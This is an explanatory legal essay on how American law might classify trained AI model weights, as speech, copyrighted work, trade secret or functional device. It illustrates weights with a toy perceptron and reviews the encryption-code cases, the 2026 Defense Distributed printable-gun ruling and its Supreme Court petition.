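# The legal status of trained AI model weights: speech, copyrighted work, trade secret or functional device

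## What trained weights are and what turns on their legal class

The weights of an AI model are the numbers inside its neural network. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model does with the text or images a user gives it. A developer stores the weights in a file, and anyone with a copy, licensed or stolen, can run the model if they have enough hardware and a program to load it.

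The leading American companies have mostly kept their weights private. They run the models on their own servers and sell access (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and then modify and run (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

Courts, agencies and scholars disagree on how the law classifies trained weights. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent on copyright and says protection is unlikely. Different answers would suit a government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading, a company whose weights a rival has copied, and a person harmed by a model.

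### A model with three numbers

A neural network consists of many simple units. In the simplest kind, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds one further number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. For two inputs, the source code (the program as people write and read it) takes three lines:

```python
def unit(x1, x2, w1, w2, b):
    total = w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 + b
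    return 1 if total > 0 else 0
```

The weights are a separate item. Engineers usually count the bias among them, so this model has three:

```
1, 1, -1.5
```

Putting the numbers into the code gives these outputs:

| First input | Second input | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

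The unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. Changing the bias from −1.5 to −0.5 makes the same three lines of code compute OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. A reader therefore needs both the code and the numbers to know what this model does.

With both in hand, anyone can work out the toy unit on paper, but this quickly becomes impossible as models grow. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, printed the Python source of a small model beside its weights. He argued that a beginner could follow the code, while even a skilled engineer could find no meaning in the numbers. That model was tiny compared with Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and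 2.8 trillion parameters (the engineers' word for weights and biases together), with 104 billion parameters used for any one token, a word or piece of a word. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, or about four and a half bits per parameter.

Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. In Kimi K3, this is still largely multiplication and addition, and each layer's results serve as the next layer's inputs. The units in such models produce graded values, rather than only 0 or 1 as in the toy example.

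### Five parts that the law may treat differently

People say "the model" for several things at once, and a good deal of legal confusion starts there.

| Part | In the toy unit | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two inputs, one unit, a cut-off at zero | The number, size and connections of the layers |
| Training code | A rule for correcting the three numbers | Programs that make such corrections across many chips |
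| Training data | The four rows of the AND table | Very large collections of text, often with images |
| Weights | 1, 1, −1.5 | Billions or trillions of numbers |
| Outputs | A 0 or a 1 | Text, images, computer code |

Developers can release some of these and withhold others. The team behind Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters, published nearly everything, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and training code as separate items. An open-weight release only has to include the weights and enough information to run them.

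According to *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), the code that trains or runs a model can qualify for copyright as a computer program, the underlying algorithm cannot because it is a mathematical method, and individual items in the training data often belong to someone else. The copyright status of the weights is an open question.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) makes a similar division for free speech, separating a system's inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights. He argues that courts should review laws on each of them differently. He describes an algorithm as a set of instructions and weights as data on which those instructions operate. Rozenshtein, by contrast, describes weights as instructions to a machine. The toy unit fits both descriptions, since its three numbers are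 stored in memory as data, but changing one of them changes the operation from AND to OR.

A court could decide whether a model's outputs are protected speech without deciding how to classify its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, holds that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that outputs are not speech because a model has no intentions. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat outputs and weights separately. They endorse scholarship arguing that listeners have rights in AI outputs, but they describe the weights as functional parameters and sharing them as conduct.

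### How training sets the numbers, and what people choose

Suppose the toy unit starts with the weights 1 and 1.5 and a bias of −1. It gets three of the table's four rows right, but for the inputs 0 and 1 the total is 0.5, so it outputs 1 where the data have 0. An old correction rule, the perceptron rule, changes the bias and the weight of every input that was 1 by a fixed step, lowering them if the output is too high and raising them if it is too low. With a step of 0.5, the weights become 1 and 1 and the bias becomes −1.5, and the unit gets all four rows right.

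If the rule instead starts from three zeros and goes through the rows repeatedly in table order, it stops after ten corrections at 1, 0.5 and −1. These numbers also compute AND. Somebody chose the four rows, the step size, the starting point and the order, but nobody chose the final numbers.

Developers of large models use a more general method, gradient descent. A program measures how far the model's output is from a target, such as the word that actually comes next in a text. It then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats the process on the next batch of data.

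Training at this scale involves considerable human choice. Paradis stresses the judgement involved in selecting training data, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Barthold adds the choice of guardrails and of alignment objectives, which are the behaviours developers train a model towards. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) gives the most literary example. Employees of the AI company Anthropic, chiefly the philosopher Amanda Askell, write a long normative document called a constitution, and the company trains its Claude models on it to form their character.

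Others see almost no direct human contribution to the weights. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, point out that no human writes weights and no human can read them. Leading specialists needed months and large computing resources even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, consider a developer who wants a model to express certain views and so gathers suitable texts and updates the weights until such outputs become more likely. They judge this influence to be at least as abstract as that of a user who types a prompt. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) accepts that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship, but notes that the outcome is often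 both unpredictable and uninterpretable.

There is little dispute that people choose the training data and the goal, and that a program calculates the weights. Lawyers disagree about how directly a person's choices must shape the weights before they count as that person's expression, and there is no reason to expect every branch of law to draw that line in the same place.

### Four classes and the disputes they belong to

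The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, so classifying weights as speech affects whether the government can stop or punish someone for publishing them.

Copyright mostly concerns private parties. If weights are a copyrighted work, the owner can stop others from copying them and attach conditions to a licence. Copyright also creates a separate dispute over whether the weights contain copies of other people's works, because a model can memorise a text well enough to reproduce it.

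A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If trained weights qualify, a company can sue a thief who takes them or an employee who leaves with the file.

Finally, weights may be a functional device, meaning a technology or product that is important for what it does. This classification matters for export controls, which require government permission to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. It also matters for deciding who pays when a product injures someone.

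One file can belong to several of these classes at once. Paradis, who wants the highest level of speech protection for language models, sees no reason why intellectual property and trade-secret laws would stop applying to them. A developer who publishes its weights, however, gives up the secret but keeps any copyright it has. Weights might also fit none of these classes well. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* says that copyright and trade-secret law are hard to apply to weights, and that contract terms are a developer's last real defence.

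How one field of law classifies something does not settle how another will. American copyright law protects object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but Rozenshtein notes that courts have avoided holding that sending someone object code is protected expression under the First Amendment. Henderson and Lemley argue that too little human authorship goes into weights for copyright, but they decline to conclude that weights also lack First Amendment protection, which may require a different level of human control. Paradis supports his free-speech argument by analogy to the copyright rule that protects the selection and arrangement of material in a compilation. A court could accept that rule without accepting his constitutional conclusion.

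### The free-speech tests

Of the four classes, speech has the most elaborate rules. Every case raises the questions of coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether the speaker wins once a court has weighed the government's reasons. If there is no coverage, the government ordinarily needs only a rational basis for its law. A speaker may lose even when there is coverage. Rozenshtein gives the example of someone who distributes weights as a protest against AI regulation. He writes that the First Amendment would apply to that act, but the government would still prevail if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if the restriction went no further than necessary.

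How closely a court examines the government's reasons for a law depends largely on what triggers the law. A content-based law applies because of what someone says. TechFreedom's *AI outputs are protected by the First Amendment* classifies bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice as content-based. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume at night, applies regardless of the message.

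Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of pursuing it. Most laws fail this test, though Paradis observes that national security laws sometimes survive.

Content-neutral laws, and laws on conduct that happens to carry a message, face intermediate scrutiny. The best-known version of this test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. As Salib and colleagues quote the test, the law must further "an important or substantial governmental interest", that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on speech must be no greater than is essential. Even so, the government does not have to find the least restrictive option. They give the example of a ban on open fires in a dry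 year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication in advance or makes the publisher ask permission. Courts presume such rules invalid. A district court held that the US government imposed one in the 1990s when it required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get State Department approval before he shared a paper on encryption.

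### A ban on publishing dangerous weights

One hypothetical law makes the four classes easier to compare. Imagine that Congress enacts this sentence: *No person may publish the weights of any AI model above the danger threshold stated in this Act.*

The threshold could come from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let the government prohibit a model's release or use only if there were an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical ban is narrower than the draft because it covers only publication, so a developer could still train the model, use it, sell access to it from its own servers, and publish the source code and the research. It is also broader, because it binds anyone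 who holds the file, including people who had no part in making it.

Legislators have come close to such a rule. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain mass-casualty capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. Salib and colleagues acknowledged that a developer that released its weights openly could probably not take those precautions, so the bill would have stopped some open releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) described two stronger federal proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

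The hypothetical ban has no approval procedure, but it must apply before weights are published, because a later fine would not recover the copies. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "developers lose control" once weights are public. If weights are speech, and not only a device, the ban's defenders therefore have to answer the objection to prior restraints as well as whichever scrutiny test applies.

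## Court decisions on whether computer code is speech

American judges first considered whether software controls were a prior restraint on speech during disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government required a licence to send such software abroad. Several people sued because they wanted to publish encryption code without asking permission first.

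Lawyers arguing about weights usually start from those lawsuits and a 2026 case about files for printing guns. The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code is speech, so the leading decisions come from the federal courts of appeals. Most of these courts cover a region called a circuit, and their rulings bind the trial courts in that region but not courts in other circuits. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

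### Karn: the same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its export controls applied to *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's book on encryption methods and their history and politics. The fifth part of the book prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. Officials replied within three weeks that the controls did not cover the book, but said this answer did not extend to the disks that readers could get from the author.

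A week later Karn asked about a disk holding the source code from the fifth part. This time the officials classified the item as a "defense article" under the US Munitions List, which also includes tanks, half-tracks, body armour and radar. Karn lost two appeals inside the department and sued in September 1995. He argued that controlling the disk but not the book was arbitrary, and that the control violated his freedom of speech.

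In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the trial judge, Richey (1996), ruled for the government on every claim. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive designates as a defence article, so Richey declined to consider whether officials had misapplied their list of defence articles. Both sides agreed that this bar did not cover the constitutional claims. On free speech, he held that the regulation was content-neutral and passed the *O'Brien* test for intermediate scrutiny. He also described the dispute as a political question for the President and Congress.

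A judge who applies *O'Brien* has already found, or assumed, that the First Amendment has some bearing on the case. *Karn* is therefore a ruling about protection and gives little help on coverage. It also carries little authority, because the government changed its regulations while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

The government argued that a disk should be treated differently from a printed listing because it made encrypting messages easier and more reliable. Karn's lawyers replied that the book's detailed explanations were more useful than the disk. If the government was right, its rule depended on what an item enabled people to do rather than on the ideas it contained, which is the usual reason for calling a rule content-neutral. But anyone with the book and some patience could type the code into a computer,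 which weakens the government's distinction.

### Bernstein: a famous opinion that the court withdrew

Less than a month after *Karn*, a trial judge in California treated encryption code quite differently. Daniel Bernstein had sued the State Department in February 1995, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records three rulings by Judge Marilyn Patel in his favour. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system was a prior restraint without adequate procedural safeguards.

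Just before the December ruling, the government moved regulation of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added that department to his lawsuit. In August 1997 Patel held that the regulations were still an unconstitutional prior restraint. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, then suspended the order while the government appealed.

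A panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. Bernstein had challenged the licensing rule as a whole, not only its application to him. The judges could allow that kind of challenge only if what the rule controlled was closely connected to expression, so they had to decide whether encryption source code is expressive.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals judge Krause (2026) wrote that the *Bernstein* majority relied on the fact that programmers write source code for people to understand, and on evidence of how cryptographers used it. Cryptographers stated hypotheses in code precisely enough for others to test them, and they reviewed one another's work by reading it. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote for the majority, compared this to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs,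 according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Fletcher objected to the licensing system because it set no time limit or clear standard for decisions.

The ruling covered only source code in the field of cryptography, and the record included many declarations from people in that field. The majority expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein had not presented evidence of its expressive uses. Judge Myron Bright agreed with the result but added that encryption source code also controls computers, a function the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and he thought this remained its main purpose even when an academic shared the code to show how the machine worked.

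People still cite *Bernstein* as the case that made code speech, often without mentioning how it ended. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to have a larger panel rehear the appeal and withdrew the earlier panel's opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then changed the regulations again before the rehearing could take place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case without prejudice in April 2000, so Bernstein could sue again, and returned it to Patel.

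The new regulations loosened controls on open-source encryption, but Bernstein argued that they were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. In Krause's shorter account, the appeals court vacated the panel's opinion for a rehearing that it then cancelled as moot. On either account, Bernstein obtained looser rules but no binding appellate precedent, though later judges can still adopt the panel's reasoning.

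### Junger: source code in general

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, submitted a declaration supporting Bernstein and filed his own lawsuit against the same regulations. He wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students and others how computers work. He lost at trial in July 1998. Venable (1998), the law firm representing Karn, told the judge in Karn's case about the ruling and noted that the Ohio judge had expressly disagreed with Patel.

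The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, sided with Junger in 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

The Sixth Circuit's holding is broader than the one in *Bernstein*. Krause points out that the Ninth Circuit had examined how cryptographers actually used source code, whereas the Sixth Circuit found it enough that people could use it expressively. On that reasoning, a programmer who posts source code has First Amendment coverage without having to prove anything about readers or purposes.

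The Sixth Circuit recognised that source code also makes computers do things, but it considered this when deciding how much the government may regulate code, after finding that the First Amendment covers it. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply it. Junger therefore won on First Amendment coverage of source code without a ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional. He did not ask the court to rule on object code.

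### Vartuli and Corley: who receives the code

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, made the answer depend on the audience. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a company that sold a program that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. The company told customers to follow the signals mechanically. The regulator wanted the company to register as a trading adviser, and the company objected that its software was speech.

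The court held that software sold to give customers currency trading instructions to obey was not protected speech. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the customer was to act "without the intercession of the mind or the will". The judges distinguished this from distributing software to convey information or opinions. The case might have been different for a customer who studied the program to learn about currency markets instead of simply obeying it.

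A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley had posted the source and object code of a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids trafficking in tools for breaking copy protection, and he defended himself with the First Amendment. The court sorted the ways in which a programmer might communicate through code:

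| Who receives the code | The Second Circuit's view, as Krause describes it |
|---|---|
| A computer | Never speech in the constitutional sense |
| A user who runs the program | Sometimes speech, for instance if it conveys information that engages the user's mind or will |
| Another programmer who can read it | Speech, whether source code or object code |

Corley's posting fell in the last row, so the First Amendment covered it, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because the law applied to his program for its capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD, and that capacity was not speech. The judges thought that needing a person to start the program did not make its function any more expressive.

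Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment protects both source code and object code between programmers, whereas Rozenshtein found that courts had avoided any such holding for object code. The two readings can be reconciled because Corley had posted both forms together and lost anyway, so the court did not have to decide whether object code alone would have been speech. A lawyer arguing for a file that only machines can read can cite *Corley*, but not as a decision that such a file is protected.

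*Corley* also lets a government that bans a program because of what it makes computers do concede that the program is speech between programmers and still expect intermediate scrutiny.

### Defense Distributed: files for printing guns

For about twenty years after *Corley*, the appeals courts seemed to agree that publishing code is speech. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that every circuit to address the issue had reached that conclusion, though the government had conceded the point. The disagreement that followed arose in cases involving Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number.

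Starting in 2015, the company had already fought the federal government over export controls on these files. Courts refused to suspend the controls, and, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts, the parties settled before any court resolved the First Amendment question.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to unlicensed people in the state "digital instructions" that can be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm or a component. The company resumed online publication in 2020 but screened out New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. It challenged the state's actions together with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted to receive the files and publish their own.

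The companies argued that all computer code is protected expression. In 2023 the trial judge rejected that argument and found that their complaint lacked enough information about the files. He told them what to add and allowed them to amend the complaint, but they appealed without changing it.

On 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal. Writing for the panel, Krause agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that courts cannot assume that it does, because all code is functional. Anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent behind it.

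Krause relied on older cases about conduct to support this burden. The Supreme Court has held that a person who claims an act is expressive, such as sleeping in a park as a protest, must first show that the First Amendment applies. People who publish a pamphlet do not normally have to show this, because a pamphlet is already speech. Much of the disagreement about code is over whether courts should start by treating it as speech, like a pamphlet, or as conduct.

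### The five considerations

Krause told courts to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, the purpose of the code, and what it communicates, if anything. She did not rank these considerations or say how many a publisher must satisfy. Her discussion of *Bernstein* supplies a case that would probably pass, and Defense Distributed's complaint shows what was missing:

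| Consideration | Bernstein's encryption code | Defense Distributed's files, as the company described them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code | At least seven technical and text formats, without saying which technical ones are ready for a printer |
| Use in context | Testing hypotheses, peer review | Building and altering digital models; little on what each file does in the printing process |
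| Who communicates with whom | A scientist with other scientists | A company with its recipients, without saying whether they read the files or only feed them to machines |
| Purpose | Expressing an idea, and encrypting messages | Expression of technical, scientific, artistic and political matter "in the abstract" |
| What the code communicates | An encryption method | Unspecified information about firearms and their components |

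Nothing in the list excludes functional code from First Amendment coverage. Bernstein's program would have encrypted messages, and Krause accepts that code can both perform a function and express an idea. Unlike under *Junger*, the publisher must supply evidence that the code is expressive, and must allege that expression in some detail at the very start of a lawsuit.

### What the panel left open

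The panel found that the complaint had too little detail to determine whether printable-gun files are purely functional. One problem was that the company had not identified which of its files New Jersey's law restricted. Some were plain text about federal firearms statutes, and the law does not restrict such files. The complaint described others only as "concerning" a pistol or a rifle magazine, and Krause observed that such a file might contain a history of the weapon.

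The other problem was that Defense Distributed had not properly explained how the files covered by the law work. It distinguished computer-aided design files, which are not ready for a 3D printer, from computer-aided manufacturing files, which are. It alleged that neither type runs by itself and that both are "mere information stores". Krause acknowledged that such files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, but she declined to classify them without a proper explanation.

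The case ended there, so the panel did not address the level of scrutiny, the prior restraint objection or whether New Jersey's law is content-based. A better-prepared publisher could show the same court that the First Amendment covers similar files, and New Jersey would then have to justify its law.

Still, the statement about purely functional code was necessary to the dismissal. Defense Distributed had argued that all code is speech, and its thin complaint would have been enough if the panel had agreed.

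The court also rejected a claim that the law was unconstitutionally vague. The company argued that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer, since one programmer might succeed with a file that another found useless. Krause replied that the law covers a narrow class of files, and that whether a file can program a printer is a question of fact, which courts can decide on evidence. The vagueness ruling matters to any legislature that wants to restrict files by what they can do.

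### Bank robbery and the musical score

Krause's main argument against automatic coverage came from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's 2000 article *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, which criticised *Junger*. Kerr observed that almost any act can communicate something. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, and kicking a person in the shins conveys the idea of a kick in the shins, but neither act is protected speech. If code were speech simply because a programmer can learn from it, the same reasoning would cover these acts too. It would also cover a padlock, the physical counterpart of encryption, since a locksmith can learn from one by taking it apart.

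The objection defeats the broadest form of the claim that code is speech. A person who releases ransomware cannot escape punishment by arguing that other programmers might study it. Krause gives ransomware and destructive viruses as examples, and adds that manufacturers have no absolute First Amendment defence when products running on defective code cause damage.

This argument is less persuasive against Junger himself, who proposed to publish a text that people could read. The closest physical comparison is a manual on bank robbery, which is ordinarily speech even if a robber uses it. Code complicates the comparison because a computer can carry out the instructions once someone loads them.

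Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score because of that complication. She accepted that reading a score takes training and that musicians communicate through scores. But she held that playing and composing music are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, whereas written code can make a machine perform a task that expresses nothing. A player-piano roll is perhaps closer to code than a score, since it operates a machine, but the machine's output is still music. Her distinction therefore depends on what the instructions produce as well as on who or what follows them.

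Defense Distributed also argued that its files were speech because they were information, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and distributing information is speech. Krause answered that the remark was not part of the holding. The Court in *Sorrell* had assumed that the information, records of which drugs doctors prescribed, might be a mere commodity, and it struck down the law for discriminating against a viewpoint. She thought aeronautical charts were a better comparison. They convey information, but an earlier court had treated them as products.

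### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and in August Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). They ask whether the First Amendment automatically covers "communicative" code, or whether its publisher must first show further signs that it is expressive. They also raise a long-running dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

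Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit has created a circuit split, one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes cases. Under *Junger*, a court first finds that the First Amendment covers the code, then considers the code's function when deciding how much regulation to allow. Under Krause's ruling, the court considers function earlier, which can end the case before the government has to justify the regulation. Blackman and Flores prefer the older order because it resembles the Supreme Court's treatment of threats and incitement. Both can cause real harm, but the Court still treats them as speech and asks when the government may punish them.

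Those who argue that code is speech also point out that the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to films in 1952, the internet in 1997 and video games in 2011. The comparison with these media is reasonable for source code that people read but weaker for code that nobody reads, because films and games reach a human audience even when a machine plays them.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s reasoning by name, but the conflict between the circuits may affect fewer cases than the petition suggests. The First Amendment would very likely cover a professor who posts source code to teach programming in either circuit. The circuits would reach different results for someone who publishes source code without saying who reads it or why.

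The claim of a wider consensus against the Third Circuit is harder to support. *Vartuli* and *Corley* had already held that some communication through code falls outside the First Amendment, and Krause relied on both. Blackman and Flores, however, say *Vartuli* was decided as it was because the software bypassed the customer's judgement, not merely because it was functional. They add that their clients' files produce nothing until someone supplies further software, materials and judgement.

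The thin complaint may also make the Court reluctant to hear the case. The word "communicative" in the question assumes something that Krause found the complaint had not shown. Blackman and Flores answer that more technical detail would not remove the conflict over the rule. They warn that publishers of unfamiliar technology will need something close to expert testimony in their first filing, before discovery has begun. That fairly describes the burden the Third Circuit's approach imposes, although their clients had an opportunity to add the missing facts and declined it.

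Two weeks after Krause's decision, a federal trial judge in Florida found her approach persuasive and adopted the five considerations in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*. The judge refused temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the facts needed to apply those considerations.

New Jersey initially chose not to answer the petition. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), shows that the Court had already scheduled the petition for its 9 October conference when it asked for a response on 24 September. New Jersey obtained a month's extension and filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December 2026, the docket listed no later order.

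A refusal to hear the case would not endorse Krause's reasoning, but it would leave both rules in force. A programmer in Ohio could then rely on *Junger* for coverage of source code, while one in New Jersey would have to plead facts about the code's readers, uses and purpose.

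## Are weights themselves speech? The arguments and the replies

None of the code cases involved trained weights, so lawyers argue about weights by comparison. Rozenshtein made a detailed case against speech status in April 2024, and Trevino and Nikolich reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. The argument has four steps:

1. People do not use weights to tell each other ideas.
2. People cannot read weights.
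3. The main use of weights is to make a machine act.
4. Sharing weights is therefore conduct, and the First Amendment does not ordinarily cover it.

Rozenshtein wrote at one point that weights function "solely" as machine-readable instructions, and at another that they serve "primarily" as instructions, which allows for exceptions. The difference has mattered more since the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling, in which Krause placed only purely functional code outside the First Amendment.

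### Sharing weights to communicate results

Most people who download weights probably want a working model, but researchers can also exchange them to check each other's claims. If researchers claim that a new training method makes models more truthful and post the weights, others can test the same model and look for failures the researchers missed. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter from digital-rights groups and academics, says that open models support reproducible research. It also quotes a paper on auditing by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that access to weights lets an auditor interpret a model more thoroughly.

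Rozenshtein relies here on Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though a locksmith can learn from it. Kerr limited his point to cases where an object conveys only information about itself. Weights that accompany a paper can be evidence for a claim about something else, such as the training method.

That answers Kerr, but it may not be enough to show that weights are speech. The paper states the claim, and the weights only help others check it. A biologist who sends a colleague a culture of bacteria also helps her check a published result, and we would not normally call the culture speech. The case for weights is stronger because they consist of symbols, which people have at least some chance of reading.

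### Meaning found only with tools

People can work out what the toy unit's three numbers do, and no legal rule sets how many numbers are too many. Rozenshtein says that to work out what a real model's weights do, people must either run them or use "sophisticated computational analysis". Engineers call such analysis interpretability research and use it to look for patterns inside a network that correspond to a concept or a step in a calculation.

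The fact that people need a tool to read weights cannot be a complete objection to treating them as speech. Paradis, who argues that the weights of language models are speech, points out that nearly all electronic speech takes a form that people cannot read, such as the etchings on a CD-ROM or pulses in an optical fibre. The Second Circuit similarly said in *Corley* that a novel written as a string of ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, quotes this passage in its comment to the government, CDT (2024).

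A CD player, however, recovers what somebody recorded, while interpretability researchers often look for things that nobody deliberately put into the model and that its developer may not know about. Their work resembles a geologist's analysis of a rock core, which can reveal much about ancient climates even though the person who drilled the core said nothing by handing it over.

Paradis concedes that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does and generally do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. But he replies that existing doctrine requires neither a faithful copy nor a discrete idea. Music has no literal meaning, yet the Supreme Court protects a song's music as strongly as its lyrics.

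Comparing weights to music is less convincing than comparing them to CDs, because listeners hear the music itself. Relying on a tool seems acceptable when the tool delivers to a person something the sender meant to convey. Weights trained only to reproduce one poem would be a clumsy way to send it, but they should count as speech. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to say what the tools are supposed to recover from the weights.

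### Weights as scientific data

A developer might concede that nobody meant anything by the individual numbers but argue that they are still scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, which is also hard to read. Rozenshtein raises this objection himself and accepts that weights are in some sense a highly compressed version of the training data. He answers that people mainly use weights as part of the instructions for inference, not as "an abstract description of some underlying reality".

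His answer is weaker than it seems, because data often control machines. A seismograph's readings can set off an automatic alarm, but a scientist who publishes those readings is still publishing data.

A better reply is that weights describe their training data poorly. The toy unit learned AND twice from the same four rows but ended with different weights, because individual weights depend partly on their starting values. Two working seismographs in the same place should give matching readings. A developer can still say that both sets of weights capture the same pattern, but then the information is in what each set computes as a whole, which people usually discover by running it.

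### Sorrell and the dissemination of information

Read literally, the remark in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and distributing information is speech would make posting weights speech. Krause gave the remark little force, but she acknowledged in a footnote that the Supreme Court saw "a strong argument" for treating the prescription records in that case as speech. A court outside the Third Circuit could give the remark more force.

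*Sorrell* would help developers even if, as the Court assumed, the records were a mere commodity. The statute stopped pharmacies from selling the records to certain buyers, and the state wanted to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its goals. A ban on the weights of models trained to favour one political party would face the same objection, even if weights were only a commodity. The hypothetical ban on dangerous weights would not, because its threshold has nothing to do with opinions.

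Defense Distributed had also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which concerned a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call between union leaders. The Supreme Court compared delivering the recording to delivering a handbill or pamphlet. This comparison helps developers because a tape, like a file of weights, can't be read by eye. But Krause stressed that the conversation was itself speech on a public issue, and that the purpose of delivering the tape was to give the recipient its words. Someone who posts weights so that others can run a model has a different purpose.

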